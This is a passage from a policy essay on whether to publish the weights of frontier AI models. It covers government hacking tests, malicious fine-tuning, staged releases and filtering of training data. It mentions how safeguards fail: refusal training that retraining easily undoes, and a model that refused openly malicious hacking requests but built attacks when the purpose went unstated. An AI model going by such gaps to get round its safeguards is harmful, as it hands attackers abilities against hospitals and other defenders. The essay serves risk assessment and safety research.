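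The simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, so a well-defended company would be much harder to attack. But a small hospital may not be well defended. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 broke into AISI's hardest network, but GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's November model, did. If open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

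### Developers' tests before open release

An open model's test scores at release can understate its danger, because someone may retrain it. Before OpenAI released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to make one as dangerous as they could, which *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls "malicious fine-tuning". They gave the model web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately trained it on hacking challenges.

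Both versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that fell below OpenAI's "High" danger level in biology and hacking. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the open model had not reached that level either. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compared it with other open models, and on most biology tests at least one of them scored about as well or better. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available in open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

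This is a much better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions. But OpenAI judged its own product, and its researchers could not try training methods that had not been invented yet. Comparing a new model with other open models can also miss gradual increases in risk. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5 percent more effective than the last, no single release looks important, but together they make attackers 63 percent more effective. Developers should therefore also compare a new model with a fixed starting point, such as the open models available a year earlier.

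Developers that find a danger can delay release or reduce the model's abilities, and Chinese companies have tried both. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai said in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and it gave selected security partners early access. noze's *GLM-5.3* reports that the weights appeared three days early, on August 25. The partners therefore had about 11 days, but the hospital in the earlier patching example needs 60 days to install a repair.

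*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured and deliberately lowered the model's skill at writing working exploits before publishing the weights. AISI's later results suggest that this was not enough. Moonshot may well have weakened exploit-writing, but breaking into a network also takes other skills, such as finding passwords and moving between machines. Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks. A developer that limits one skill should test whether the model can still carry out the whole attack.

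### Making weights safer

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and AISI says that the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests is often easy to reverse. Some safeguards are incomplete even before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI gave it, but it never refused any of ten technical tasks that asked it to build attacks without mentioning a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

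A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text), after filtering out documents that might help someone make a biological weapon. The strongest filter removed about 8 percent of documents from the main phase of training and 9 percent from the final phase, without noticeably harming the models' other abilities. When researchers tried to teach the missing knowledge back, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models with safeguards added only after training. Combining the filter with later safeguards worked best.

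But these models were far smaller than frontier models. At the chip prices in the earlier fine-tuning example, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens costs less than $20, so a determined group could afford much more training. The group would still have to collect suitable text and be able to tell whether the model's answers were right. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool, so a terrorist who already had the right papers might still get help understanding them.

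Filtering training data is less suited to limiting hacking ability, because the knowledge a hacker needs overlaps with ordinary programming. Models can also learn to hack by practicing. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, says that all the model's gains over GLM-5.2 came from later training on the same base model, and that its hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Filtering the base model's training text would not have prevented that later training.

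### Research and independence

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not limit the review the way OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's investigation in August. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to weights. Tamper resistance research is an example, since nobody outside the developer can test whether a closed model's weights resist retraining. But much of this research can use models below the frontier, so the need for weights is a stronger argument for open release in general than for publishing the most dangerous models.

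A hospital that runs its own copy of an open model also doesn't depend on a company or government that might withdraw it. When Anthropic had to switch off its two best models in June, customers who had a suitable open model could have kept working. This independence reduces risk when a security team needs a model during an attack, and it prevents one faulty update from disabling every hospital at once. But the hospital must install improvements itself, and may keep using a flawed version for years.

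### Releases that nobody can reverse

Because a developer cannot recall published weights, waiting before release can be valuable. Suppose that publishing a model would be worth $20 million a month to its users, but that there is a 5 percent chance the model has an undiscovered danger that would cause $4 billion in harm if anyone could download it. Suppose also that four months of closed use would reveal such a danger half the time. Waiting would cost $80 million in lost benefits and avoid $100 million in expected harm, so the developer should wait.

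If another company is certain to publish an equally dangerous model next month, most of the $100 million saving disappears. Developers in China published the leading open models of 2026, and American law could not have stopped them. An American ban on open release would deprive hospitals of future American open models while leaving the ransomware gang with GLM-5.3.

Foreign open releases are a good reason to tolerate an American release that is no better than the best foreign open model, since it adds little risk. That reasoning doesn't extend to a model as capable as today's best closed ones, which would give attackers abilities they would otherwise have to wait several months for.

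Governments can somewhat influence the size of the gap. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai may have built GLM-5.2 partly by copying the outputs of two American models without permission. Axios reports that Z.ai did not respond to a request for comment. If this is true, better protection against copying would give defenders more time. The computing thresholds in current laws would help less. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. That is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and also below the European one. A law that also set thresholds for abilities measured in tests would be more likely to cover such a model, but enforcing it abroad would still require the developer's cooperation or an agreement with China.

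Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's attempt to weaken its model suggest that developers abroad may cooperate for their own reasons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills. OpenAI competes with those models, but AISI and CAISI do not, and their results support part of the concern.

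### Findings that would settle the choice

Unrestricted release makes sense if a model adds little to what open models could do a year earlier, even after independent testers retrain it to be as dangerous as they can. In OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss came close to this standard in 2025, although OpenAI compared it with open models from that time rather than a year earlier. Justifying the unrestricted release of a more capable model would require evidence that it helps defenders more than attackers. Researchers could track whether hospitals and software maintainers fix flaws faster after an open release and whether successful attacks become less common.

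Staged release would be better if defenders could remove most of the added danger within a known period. If a closed trial found 500 serious flaws and hospitals could patch 450 of them within 60 days, a 60-day delay would prevent far more harm than Z.ai's 11 days did. The delay would achieve little if hospitals did not install the patches in that time, or if a rival published an equivalent model in the second week. Current evidence on hacking points toward staged release for any open model that is more capable than existing ones.

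A limit on what open models can do would be justified if no realistic delay would let defenders catch up. Biological weapons are the most likely case, because a hospital can't install a patch against a new virus. There is much less evidence on this risk than on hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its hacking tests. The most useful experiment would test whether people without specialist training get further with the open model than with ordinary internet searches in harmless laboratory work that resembles the dangerous steps. If the model helped them substantially, and retraining could restore that help despite filtering, developers should not publish its weights.
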